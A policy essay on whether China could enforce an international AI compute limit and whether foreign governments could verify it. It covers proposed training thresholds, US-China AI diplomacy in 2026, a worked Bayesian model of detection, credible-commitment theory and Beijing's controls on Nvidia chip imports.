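# Chinese State Control of AI Compute and What Foreign Governments Can Verify

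## What a compute limit is, and the difference between enforcing it and proving it is kept

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation those chips can do. A compute limit is a rule that caps the size of training runs or chip clusters, or requires owners to declare those above a stated size. Researchers worried about the dangers of very capable AI have proposed international compute limits. The United States and China matter most to these proposals because most of the leading developers work there. As of early December 2026, no such limit exists. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted a cap on its computing power.

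For any future compute limit, foreign governments would need to know whether Beijing could make Chinese companies, laboratories and local officials keep it, and whether outsiders could tell that they were keeping it. The Chinese state has wide powers over industry, which would probably help it enforce a limit. It is much less clear that those powers would make the limit easier for outsiders to check, since the state could also use them to hide exceptions.

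### Why compute is the thing to limit

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. They measure the size of the job in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Chip speed is measured in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts use H100-equivalents (H100e), which count each chip by its calculating speed relative to one H100, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e.

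Large runs need many chips at once. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible figure for a big run, one H100 would take about 79 years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, while a thousand would take about 29 days.

The main reason to limit compute is the prospect of verifying the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Chips also need electricity and a building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that a site with the computing power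 of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

Few companies can make the chips, too. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, stop production. Whether this holds for China depends on where its chips come from. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to them because they were trying to build their own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought they were probably many years behind.

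Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability every year, so a compute ceiling that looks safe when governments sign it will need lowering later. Scher and colleagues accept this and would therefore restrict some AI research as well as the size of training runs, though research is much harder to count than chips.

### What a limit could require

In the most specific example, Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring by the agreement's authorities, and anything below 10^22 would be unrestricted. These limits are low. By the estimate they use, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed ceiling. They defend their caution by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces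 dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would cause enormous harm.

The proposal would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. At the same assumed 40% utilization, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. The hardware limit therefore makes the training ceiling harder to break, at least for someone working from a single small site.

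Other proposals differ greatly from this one. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four name a threshold above which training is illegal, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Two of the four, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set the ban at 10^27 and require licensing from 10^25. They also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second respectively, or very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The choice of limit greatly affects how easily it can be checked, because large sites are much easier to find than small ones.

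Negotiators would have to agree on the unit of a compute limit as well as its size. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a rule that counts operations and ignores precision would give two different figures for the same chip. US export rules address this with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

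The possible rules also differ in what an outsider would have to confirm:

- **A cap on training operations** concerns what chips have done over time. Ten thousand H100s could spend the year lawfully answering users' questions. The same machines, in the same building, could cross the 10^24 line in about three days.
- **A duty to declare large runs** concerns completeness. An inspector can compare a declared run with records of it, but needs some other source of evidence to learn of a run that nobody declared.
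- **A cap on cluster size** concerns where hardware stands. This is the most physical of the three and probably the easiest to check from outside, though it leaves open what the permitted clusters are doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide the checker's work into three tasks: making sure that known chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that no existing chips remain hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. If it fails, the monitors see only the compute that its owners chose to disclose.

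### Enforceable and verifiable

Enforceability is a state's ability to make the actors under its authority keep a limit. Verifiability is a foreign government's ability to tell, from evidence it can trust, whether the limit is kept. People often treat the two as the same, which does little harm for a purely domestic law, because the state that enforces the law is also the one that needs to know whether it is kept. The distinction matters for an international limit, because a foreign government also needs to know, and the police, regulators and grid companies that enforce the limit do not answer to it.

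A recent pledge shows how a limit can be easy for each government to enforce on itself but hard for the other to verify. According to Bessent's account in AsiaOne, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Each president can order his own armed forces to keep a person involved in these decisions. Both governments may be keeping the pledge, but neither has an obvious way to check the other, because the evidence is in the software and procedures of foreign command posts. The pledge's scope is also unclear, since Bessent referred once to any military decision and once only to major military operations. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

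The United States illustrates the reverse case. Suppose Washington promised that no American company would build a cluster above 100,000 H100e. Chinese analysts could follow much of what happened next from public material such as building permits, company documents and satellite images, which the research group Epoch AI already uses to catalogue the largest data centres. It is less clear that Washington has the power to keep the promise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on the AI talks planned between the two countries, describes US authority specific to frontier models as close to non-existent. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require companies to give the government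 up to 30 days' access to models before release.

The example is imperfect because Washington does have some power over AI companies. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model, and Congress could create other powers. But limiting how many chips a company may install would take a different power from restricting who may use a model. Under the law as it stood, Beijing might well have seen a breach that Washington had no clear authority to stop.

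China's position on a compute limit could resemble the Shenzhen pledge more than the American case, in that the government would have strong authority to enforce the limit at home but foreigners could confirm little about whether it was kept. The strength of the resemblance depends partly on who breaks the limit, because a government's power to punish a disobedient company does not protect against a breach the government itself has ordered.

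### Where US-China diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of US administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because the generalist diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had no technical capacity or authority over frontier models behind them.

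Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to restart official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI session within the September round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

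On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and to hold an AI dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

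The two governments' public positions on anything more ambitious are some way apart. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan), which would probably rule out an international inspectorate for AI chips. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, a position it repeated on 28 September while offering to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also reports Bessent's forecast that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

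The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions followed in November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. These steps provide for talks, warnings and a human role in the use of force, but none of them limits compute, so a country could honour them all while building as many data centres as it liked.

The existing restrictions on Chinese compute come from American export controls. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and the Commerce Department had tightened its rules the same week, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Washington imposes these rules unilaterally, and Beijing has promised nothing under them, so they give no practice in checking whether China keeps a limit it has accepted.

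Research on verification has concentrated on the technical side. Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) assume that governments successfully carry out the necessary measures. They say their study does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which they think may become obstacles before the technical limits do.

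Scher and colleagues go further, with an agreement that supports independent checking by both powers and would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. But they rely on intelligence services and each member country's own law-enforcement agencies to find the chips. Chinese police could therefore end up compiling much of the list that foreign inspectors would work from. That list could expose a company that was hiding chips from the Chinese government, but the US government would learn little from it if the Chinese government itself were hiding them.

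## Two ways a limit can fail, and what silence tells an outsider

A compute limit can be broken with or without the central government's approval. An unauthorised breach occurs when a firm, an official or a local government acts against the central government's will, for example when a company hides chips from Beijing. A state-sanctioned breach is one that the central government has ordered or knowingly permitted, such as a ministry hiding chips on Beijing's orders. Foreign governments would need different evidence to detect each kind, and would probably want to respond to them differently.

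The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, made a similar distinction between voluntary defection, when a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, and involuntary defection, when a leader cannot keep a promise because people at home will not go along. Putnam pictured every leader bargaining at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and one with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support a deal needs. His main case was the 1978 Bonn summit, where President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Carter's partners worried more that he could not get the measure through at home than that he would cheat, but they still kept their promises more than six months before he acted.

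Putnam's account fits a compute limit only loosely. He was mostly concerned with whether a deal wins approval at home, though he also counted informal resistance, such as labour unions refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. A laboratory that secretly exceeds a training cap is disobeying a deal its government has already approved. In both settings, though, the foreign partner has to work out whether the government broke its word or failed to make others comply.

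Strong domestic control should reduce unauthorised breaches but not state-sanctioned ones, in which the people at the site are obeying orders. It may even make a state-sanctioned breach easier to hide, because officials can classify the site, choose who works there and stop staff from talking to foreigners.

Several studies of verification find that methods that work well on companies work poorly on states. For forbidden training runs spread over many sites, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state groups but of low effectiveness against states. A programme run by one government has trouble reaching insiders in another government's secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a state could confine the work to a small group of vetted people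 under surveillance. It also notes that security engineers can normally trust at least one party, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, whereas a government could get designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all to collude.

Police methods have the same weakness. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent or sell to a secret project, but Chinese police would be unlikely to run one against a ministry acting on orders from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats well-resourced states as the main threat to an international agreement and assumes they will try to get around the checks.

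An unauthorised breach can also become a state-sanctioned one without any change at the site. This happens if Beijing discovers that a favoured company has exceeded the limit and decides to let it continue. Satellite images from before and after that decision would look identical.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a limit has been in force for a year and foreign governments have found no violation. How reassured they should be depends on how likely a breach was and how likely they were to detect one. Let u be the chance, before anyone looks, of an unauthorised breach during the year, and s the chance of a state-sanctioned one. Let a be the chance that foreign governments detect an unauthorised breach if one happens, and b the chance that they detect a state-sanctioned one.

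To keep the sums simple, assume that at most one kind of breach happens in the year and that there are no false alarms. Silence can then come about in three ways:

- Outsiders miss an unauthorised breach, with probability u(1 − a).
- Outsiders miss a state-sanctioned breach, with probability s(1 − b).
- There is no breach to find, with probability 1 − u − s.

The chance that a breach has happened despite the silence is the probability of a missed breach divided by the total probability of silence:

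[u(1 − a) + s(1 − b)] / [u(1 − a) + s(1 − b) + 1 − u − s]

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Arms-control researchers use more elaborate versions. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a model of an arms inspection centered on whether the host is cheating. One of the model's inputs is the inspecting country's prior beliefs about how the host would cheat. The assumption of no false alarms also appears in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which concerns the search for nuclear warheads on satellites and makes the assumption for simplicity.

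The formula measures risk, and risk can be low simply because nobody was likely to break the limit. Verifiability needs a measure of its own, which is the chance that outsiders would hear nothing if there were a breach:

[u(1 − a) + s(1 − b)] / (u + s)

This figure is the probability that outsiders miss a breach, from 0 if they catch every one to 1 if they catch none. The model assumes no false alarms when China complies, so a year without a detected breach multiplies the odds of a breach by the same figure. A value of 0.34 cuts the odds by about two-thirds, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.

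The three cases below use invented numbers. They show how the quantities interact and are not estimates for China.

| Invented case | u | s | a | b | Risk before looking | Risk after silence | State-sanctioned share of remaining risk | Chance of silence if there is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak control | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 29% | 0.34 |
| Strong control, same intent | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 7% | 4.7% | 87% | 0.66 |
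| Strong control, greater temptation | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 17% | 13% | 95% | 0.74 |

Moving from weak to strong control with the same intent makes the limit safer but harder to verify. The risk that remains after a quiet year falls from 10% to 4.7%, even though outsiders would now miss about two breaches in three instead of one in three. The risk still falls because most of the reassurance comes from the prior belief that Chinese companies obey their government. A year of silence lowers the estimate from 25% to 10% under weak control, but only from 7% to 4.7% under strong control.

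That matters when people disagree about Beijing's intentions. The two strong-control cases can also describe two American officials who see the same evidence but put the chance of a state-sanctioned breach at 5% and 15%. After a quiet year, the trusting official's estimate falls to 4.7% and the suspicious official's to 13%. They still disagree almost as much as before, and another quiet year would do little to settle the matter.

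The chance of silence is higher under strong control than under weak control with the same intent, for two reasons. Strong control removes most of the unauthorised breaches, which outsiders were good at catching, and it lowers b, the chance of catching a state-sanctioned breach, from 0.5 to 0.2. The first change alone would raise the chance of silence from 0.34 to 0.44. That part of the rise is a little artificial, because outsiders would be no worse at detecting either kind of breach and would only have fewer easy ones to find. The remaining rise, from 0.44 to 0.66, comes from better concealment, which makes outsiders worse at detecting state-sanctioned breaches.

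So the claim that central control makes a limit less verifiable depends heavily on whether the state can use that control to hide things. Its ability to do so probably varies with the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think active concealment could make a large difference even for facilities with tens of thousands of chips.

The total risk falls under strong control, but the risk of an undetected state-sanctioned breach rises from 3.0% to 4.1%. A government could probably gather more chips for a secret project than a disobedient company could, and keep it going for longer. With these numbers, if a state-sanctioned breach did about six times as much harm as an unauthorised one, the expected harm after a quiet year would be the same under strong and weak control. Above six times, weak control would be better for foreigners.

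The case with greater temptation drops the assumption that intent stays fixed. A government that expects to escape detection has more to gain from cheating, so s may rise as b falls. With the other strong-control numbers unchanged, s only has to reach about 0.115 for a quiet year to leave as much risk as it did under weak control.

Suppose outsiders also raise false alarms, and that a misread image or a bad tip leads them to report a breach in 10% of the years when China complies. Under strong control with the same intent, the risk after silence would barely change, from 4.7% to 5.2%. But only about one alarm in five would be real, compared with more than two in three under weak control. A government known for keeping its companies in line would then have reasonable grounds to dismiss accusations, including true ones.

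### Whether Beijing could blame a rogue company

A defender of central control might reply that detection matters more when it happens, because a government that everyone believes controls its companies cannot easily blame one of them when foreigners find a hidden cluster. Putnam noted that a government may present a voluntary breach as involuntary, and that outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference. He also thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able than those from a democracy to claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. He was writing about bargaining, but the same reasoning should apply to excuses. Some people would believe Washington if it said that a court had blocked it from acting or that a company had defied it, but Beijing would find it harder to explain how 50,000 chips had run for six months without its knowledge.

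Baker and colleagues propose that an agreement could oblige host governments to report violations on their territory, since a government can reasonably expect to learn of them before any international inspector does. Prompt reporting would suggest that the company was responsible, while a failure to report would suggest that the government was complicit. That failure would be stronger evidence of complicity if the state closely supervised its data centres, because it could less plausibly claim not to have known.

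This is a good argument, and blame could deter some cheating, but that depends on somebody finding the breach. In the invented cases, strong control lowers b from 0.5 to 0.2, so the penalty for a state-sanctioned breach would have to be two and a half times as large to keep the expected penalty the same. The extra embarrassment of having no excuse might or might not make the penalty that much larger. A government that expected AI to decide a military rivalry could well accept the embarrassment.

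If foreigners assume that Chinese authorities know everything, they could also make cover-ups more attractive. Suppose Beijing discovers a forbidden training run eight months after it began. Reporting it then would look like an admission that officials had tolerated it, so they might prefer to shut it down quietly or let it finish. To avoid this, an agreement would need to reward late but honest reports. But this would also give a government that had ordered a breach some room to blame a front company once it feared exposure.

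Presuming that Beijing has total control can also be unfair. China's central government has often struggled to make local officials carry out its orders, so a foreign government that treated every breach as deliberate would sometimes be wrong. It could abandon a limit that Beijing was trying to enforce.

### The power to drop the limit

A more basic difficulty is that whoever can enforce a rule can usually also stop enforcing it. North and Weingast (1989) studied this problem in seventeenth-century England in *Constitutions and Commitment*. They argued that a rule has different effects when the ruler can easily revise it, because people expect him to do so when it suits him. A ruler can make a promise believable by building a record of keeping promises, or by accepting institutions that stop him from breaking them.

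The Stuart kings had neither. They raised loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and at the end of 1609 it still owed £20,363. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent to the Crown. Giving up some of its power made the Crown a borrower people would trust, and government borrowing grew more than tenfold in the nine years after the Revolution.

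North and Weingast argue that reputation alone was not enough, because it fails when a ruler most wants to break his word. A king who expects to borrow again has reason to repay, but he cares much less about next year's loan if he may lose his throne in a war. Likewise, if Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind the United States in AI threatened their rule, they might care little about future agreements, and no independent court or legislature could hold them to this one. In the model, s could jump without any change that foreigners would notice.

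The parallel is also incomplete because an English lender knew when he had not been repaid, whereas a foreign government might not know that China had exceeded a compute limit. Institutions that restrain a ruler make him less likely to cheat, but they do not by themselves show anyone whether he has. They may indirectly help with detection, since a secret that a government must share with legislators and judges is more likely to leak.

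Checks and balances also do not always favour keeping a promise. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, revised the argument by pointing out that giving more people a veto can make a government more credible, but only under some configurations of partisan interests in the society. An American Congress that wanted to win an AI race would be a weak safeguard against a president who wanted the same. The United States may therefore differ less from China here than one would expect from its constitution.

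Autocrats face constraints too. Senior figures in a ruling party can remove a leader who damages the country's credibility, if they can organise against him safely. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, which he did not personally control. Removal is much less likely where one man controls the security services and appointments, because his potential rivals owe him their jobs and cannot confide in each other. In military disputes between 1946 and 1999, other countries resisted threats from single-party governments about as often as threats from democracies, and resisted threats from personal dictators more often. This suggests that foreigners find some autocracies believable. How far this applies to China depends on whether the rest of the Communist Party leadership could still restrain Xi.

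Even a leadership that could restrain Xi might not do so over compute. The theory concerns public threats, where the people who could punish a leader can see him back down. Only a few people would know about a secret training project, and they would probably have approved it. Fear of the party might discourage Xi from openly renouncing a limit he had signed but do little to stop him from evading it.

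If no domestic body can reliably hold Beijing to its promise, some of the restraint would have to come from abroad. Scher argues that search warrants and inspection bodies would probably need to be international, partly to avoid lax self-policing. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. It gives members the right to demand short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse, although no country has yet used that right. China could still turn inspectors away from a data centre, but other governments would see the refusal and would no longer have to interpret silence.

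## What the Chinese state controls, and where its control stops

The invented cases assumed strong central control. China's handling of AI chips since 2025 partly tests that assumption, because Beijing has repeatedly told companies which chips they may buy, and outsiders have sometimes learned how many arrived. Beijing gave most of these orders to protect Chinese chipmakers, and apparently none to limit the country's total compute. They are therefore better evidence of whether companies obey than of how well a limit on total compute would work.

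### Permission to buy foreign chips

According to press reports in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export rules. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. It is hard to tell how much the regulators contributed to that fall, because US export controls were also restricting sales.

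The H200 is a cleaner test because Trump gave Nvidia permission to sell the chip to China in December 2025. In May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had still earned nothing from the H200 there and that she did not know whether Beijing would let any in. Chinese officials relented in July, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many it needed and why, and the national total might stay below 200,000. A week later a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

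By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The United States had cleared each of them to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told companies that they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Beijing seems to have controlled imports through licences that officials grant case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

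So two companies in a country short of computing power brought in about a tenth of the chips they could have bought, even though they had a willing seller and American permission. This is probably the best public evidence that Chinese companies obey a central order on chips. But the shipments had begun only weeks before, and the figures come from two unnamed people. The companies also gave up fairly little by obeying, since a company that puts its H200s in Hong Kong, or rents chips in another country, can still use them. A limit on total compute would have to close off those options, which would give companies more reason to evade it.

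The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used a similar method in September for the RTX Pro 5500, Nvidia's newly launched workstation graphics card. It asked companies how many they planned to buy and why, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). By 20 October, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million cards, worth over $35 billion at sticker price, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). Chinese orders had passed 10 million by early December, although Nvidia planned to make only 6 million over the next one to two years, according to 정 (2026), in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*.

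Many of those orders may never lead to deliveries, since buyers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Even so, the orders seem at odds with Bessent's remark in November that Chinese buyers wanted few of the Nvidia chips available to them. They also suggest how quickly Beijing can widen what it permits. It rationed the H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, then let companies place orders for millions of a weaker card when those chipmakers could not meet demand. ByteDance and others had found in early tests that large numbers of the cards, linked together, could do the main training of small models.

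None of these reports cites a published quota. Officials told companies about the policy, and the public learned of it from unnamed people who talked to journalists. Nvidia has acknowledged the restrictions only in general terms, complaining of "China's own limits on US imports" in *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Informal instructions may work well on a few large companies that need the ministry's goodwill, but they would be a poor basis for an international limit because a foreign government could not read the rule or tell when it had changed.

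Import permission also covers only foreign chips. In December 2026 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. The report, based on four people familiar with the plans, attributes the change to new American restrictions, so it does not show obedience to Beijing.

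To limit domestic chips, Beijing would have to ration them at the factory. That looks feasible while output is small and depends heavily on one foundry, SMIC, whose expansion has been limited. Checking purchases alone would not be enough, because Alibaba and ByteDance design some of their own chips and Tencent has a stake in the chipmaker Enflame.

### State money, state sites and state companies

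Press reports in late 2025 described a ban on foreign AI chips in data centres built with state money. The government can plausibly set such a condition because it funds the construction. Responsibility for the ban seems to lie fairly high up, since Asia Society says Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing influences procurement rules for foreign AI chips in state systems through the industry ministry and the commission that manages state-owned companies.

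It is unclear how absolute the ban is. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Beijing was drafting a five-year plan of about $295 billion for a national network of AI data centres running on 80% domestic technology. If the other 20% may include foreign chips, state projects have more latitude than "ban" implies, though "technology" could cover much besides chips.

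The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, steers large data centres towards designated national hubs, many of them inland. This puts much of the compute in places the government already knows. But the policy mostly guides new construction and does not stop a company from filling an existing building elsewhere with chips. Officials can also influence who gets grid power, though local governments seeking investment have sometimes built computing centres that few customers use.

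Beijing has more direct control over the companies it owns. The state controls the three big telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, and the Party chooses their leaders. All three run data centres and cloud services, so Beijing could order them to cap their own clusters. They also run most of the long-distance fibre that a training run spread over several cities would need, so Beijing could perhaps order them to report unusual traffic between clusters run by others. But Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek are private companies, so a limit on state-controlled operators alone would miss most of the country's best-known AI developers.

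The Party has committees inside private companies, through which it can send instructions and get information without relying on a regulator. In principle, a committee could tell Beijing about an undeclared training run. But there is little public evidence that committees report such things, and their members are often the company's own managers, who would share the blame for what they reported. How useful the committees would be in enforcing a compute limit is mostly a guess.

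The state's power over a private company is easier to see when the leadership intervenes directly. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, two days before trading was due to start. The company was Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba. A government that can stop a listing of that size can surely make a company switch off a cluster, if it knows about the cluster and wants it off.

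### Restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese projects

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. The documents described projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan, built around Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 processors, which Washington restricts. AsiaOne reported that the buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. This appears to weaken the claim that Beijing keeps foreign chips out of state-funded sites.

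The money is a poor measure of how many chips were installed, though, because it includes planned investments and also pays for buildings and power systems. Developers at one site in Gansu, in the north-west, expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether any arrived. Some projects were already running restricted processors, but the documents do not show how they got them. Some local ventures may have begun before the reported ban or fallen outside it.

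A day earlier, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) described a much smaller purchase by the Shandong Computing Center, also called the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan. In 2021, the US government had put the centre on its Entity List, which restricts sales to named foreign organisations. The article cites a June 2026 award notice that lists the RTX 5090, a graphics card, and the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. The whole contract was worth 148,500 yuan (about $22,000), enough for only a few machines. It is unclear from the notice whether the card was the standard version, which needs a US licence, or one that Nvidia adapted for China.

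The Jinan purchase shows very little about Beijing's control. It may have broken American rules, but nothing in the report suggests that the Jinan centre disobeyed a Chinese order, and Nvidia's own Chinese website lists ways to buy the DGX Spark. The local government ventures are a harder case, because Beijing appears to have rules about what state-funded projects may install.

### What Chinese law says about smuggled chips

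News reports generally call a chip smuggled if it entered China in breach of US export controls. Under China's Customs Law, however, an importer commits smuggling by evading China's own customs supervision, import taxes or import restrictions. The law treats anyone who illegally buys smuggled goods directly from the smuggler the same way.

If a dealer diverts a server from Malaysia in breach of American law, but declares it at a Chinese port and pays the tax, the import is not smuggling under this definition unless China also restricts that chip. If the dealer hides the same server in a shipment of car parts, it is smuggling in both countries. It is less clear whether a data centre that later buys the server from an ordinary reseller is also smuggling. The definition covers importing and first-hand buying, but does not obviously cover a company that holds the chips without knowing how they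 arrived.

"Smuggling" is therefore ambiguous evidence that Beijing's control is weak. If importing a chip broke only American rules, its presence in China shows that Beijing tolerates the trade, not whether Beijing could stop it. Many officials presumably welcome chips that Washington is trying to withhold. Public bodies also name Nvidia products in award notices on the state's procurement website, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared punishment for buying them.

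The H200 is different, because Beijing has been licensing its import. A mainland data centre that obtained H200s without a licence would probably have evaded both Chinese and American restrictions, and a large number of such cases would be evidence of weak control. The Reuters findings group the H200 with the H100 and H800, so they do not show how common such cases are. The public notices may show only that local officials did not expect anyone in Beijing to object, and they do not show that ministries there approved.

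Even if Chinese authorities clearly tolerated breaches of American export controls, that would be only limited evidence that they would tolerate breaches of a limit Xi had signed. It would show, though, that they are comfortable with a trade they could probably reduce.

### Who would be in charge

Someone in the Chinese government would have to be responsible for a compute limit, and it is not obvious who. According to Asia Society, Xi has deliberately spread responsibility for AI since the 2022 Party Congress among senior leaders whose agencies overlap and check one another. The industry ministry, which has been collecting companies' chip-buying plans, falls under Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. The planning agency formally belongs to another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, but a third, He Lifeng, keeps influence inside it. The Cyberspace Administration, which registers generative AI services,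 sits under a Party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

Each agency deals with a different stage of a model's development. A company might clear its chip purchases with the industry ministry, fit its data centre into the planning agency's scheme and register the finished model with the Cyberspace Administration. None of the three is clearly responsible for counting the operations used in training. Registration comes closest, since it involves a security assessment, but it concerns services that a company wants to offer. A laboratory that trained a model and kept it to itself might have no reason to register.

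Civilian ministries have even less control over the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. A ministry could not cap the military's computing clusters on its own authority. The military follows commercial AI through its own science and technology commission, which has local teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen.

China also has no agency with clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Several institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can test models, but they cannot order a developer to do anything. Officials can count chips without understanding what a model can do, so this gap matters less for enforcing a compute limit than for lowering one. An agency that mainly promotes industry would be badly placed to argue for a lower limit.

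The industry ministry wants Chinese chipmakers to grow and the planning agency wants more data centres, so both would have a conflict of interest in enforcing a compute limit. That conflict may be a bigger obstacle than their overlapping mandates. Existing controls push companies towards different chips, while a compute limit would require the same officials to make companies go without chips.

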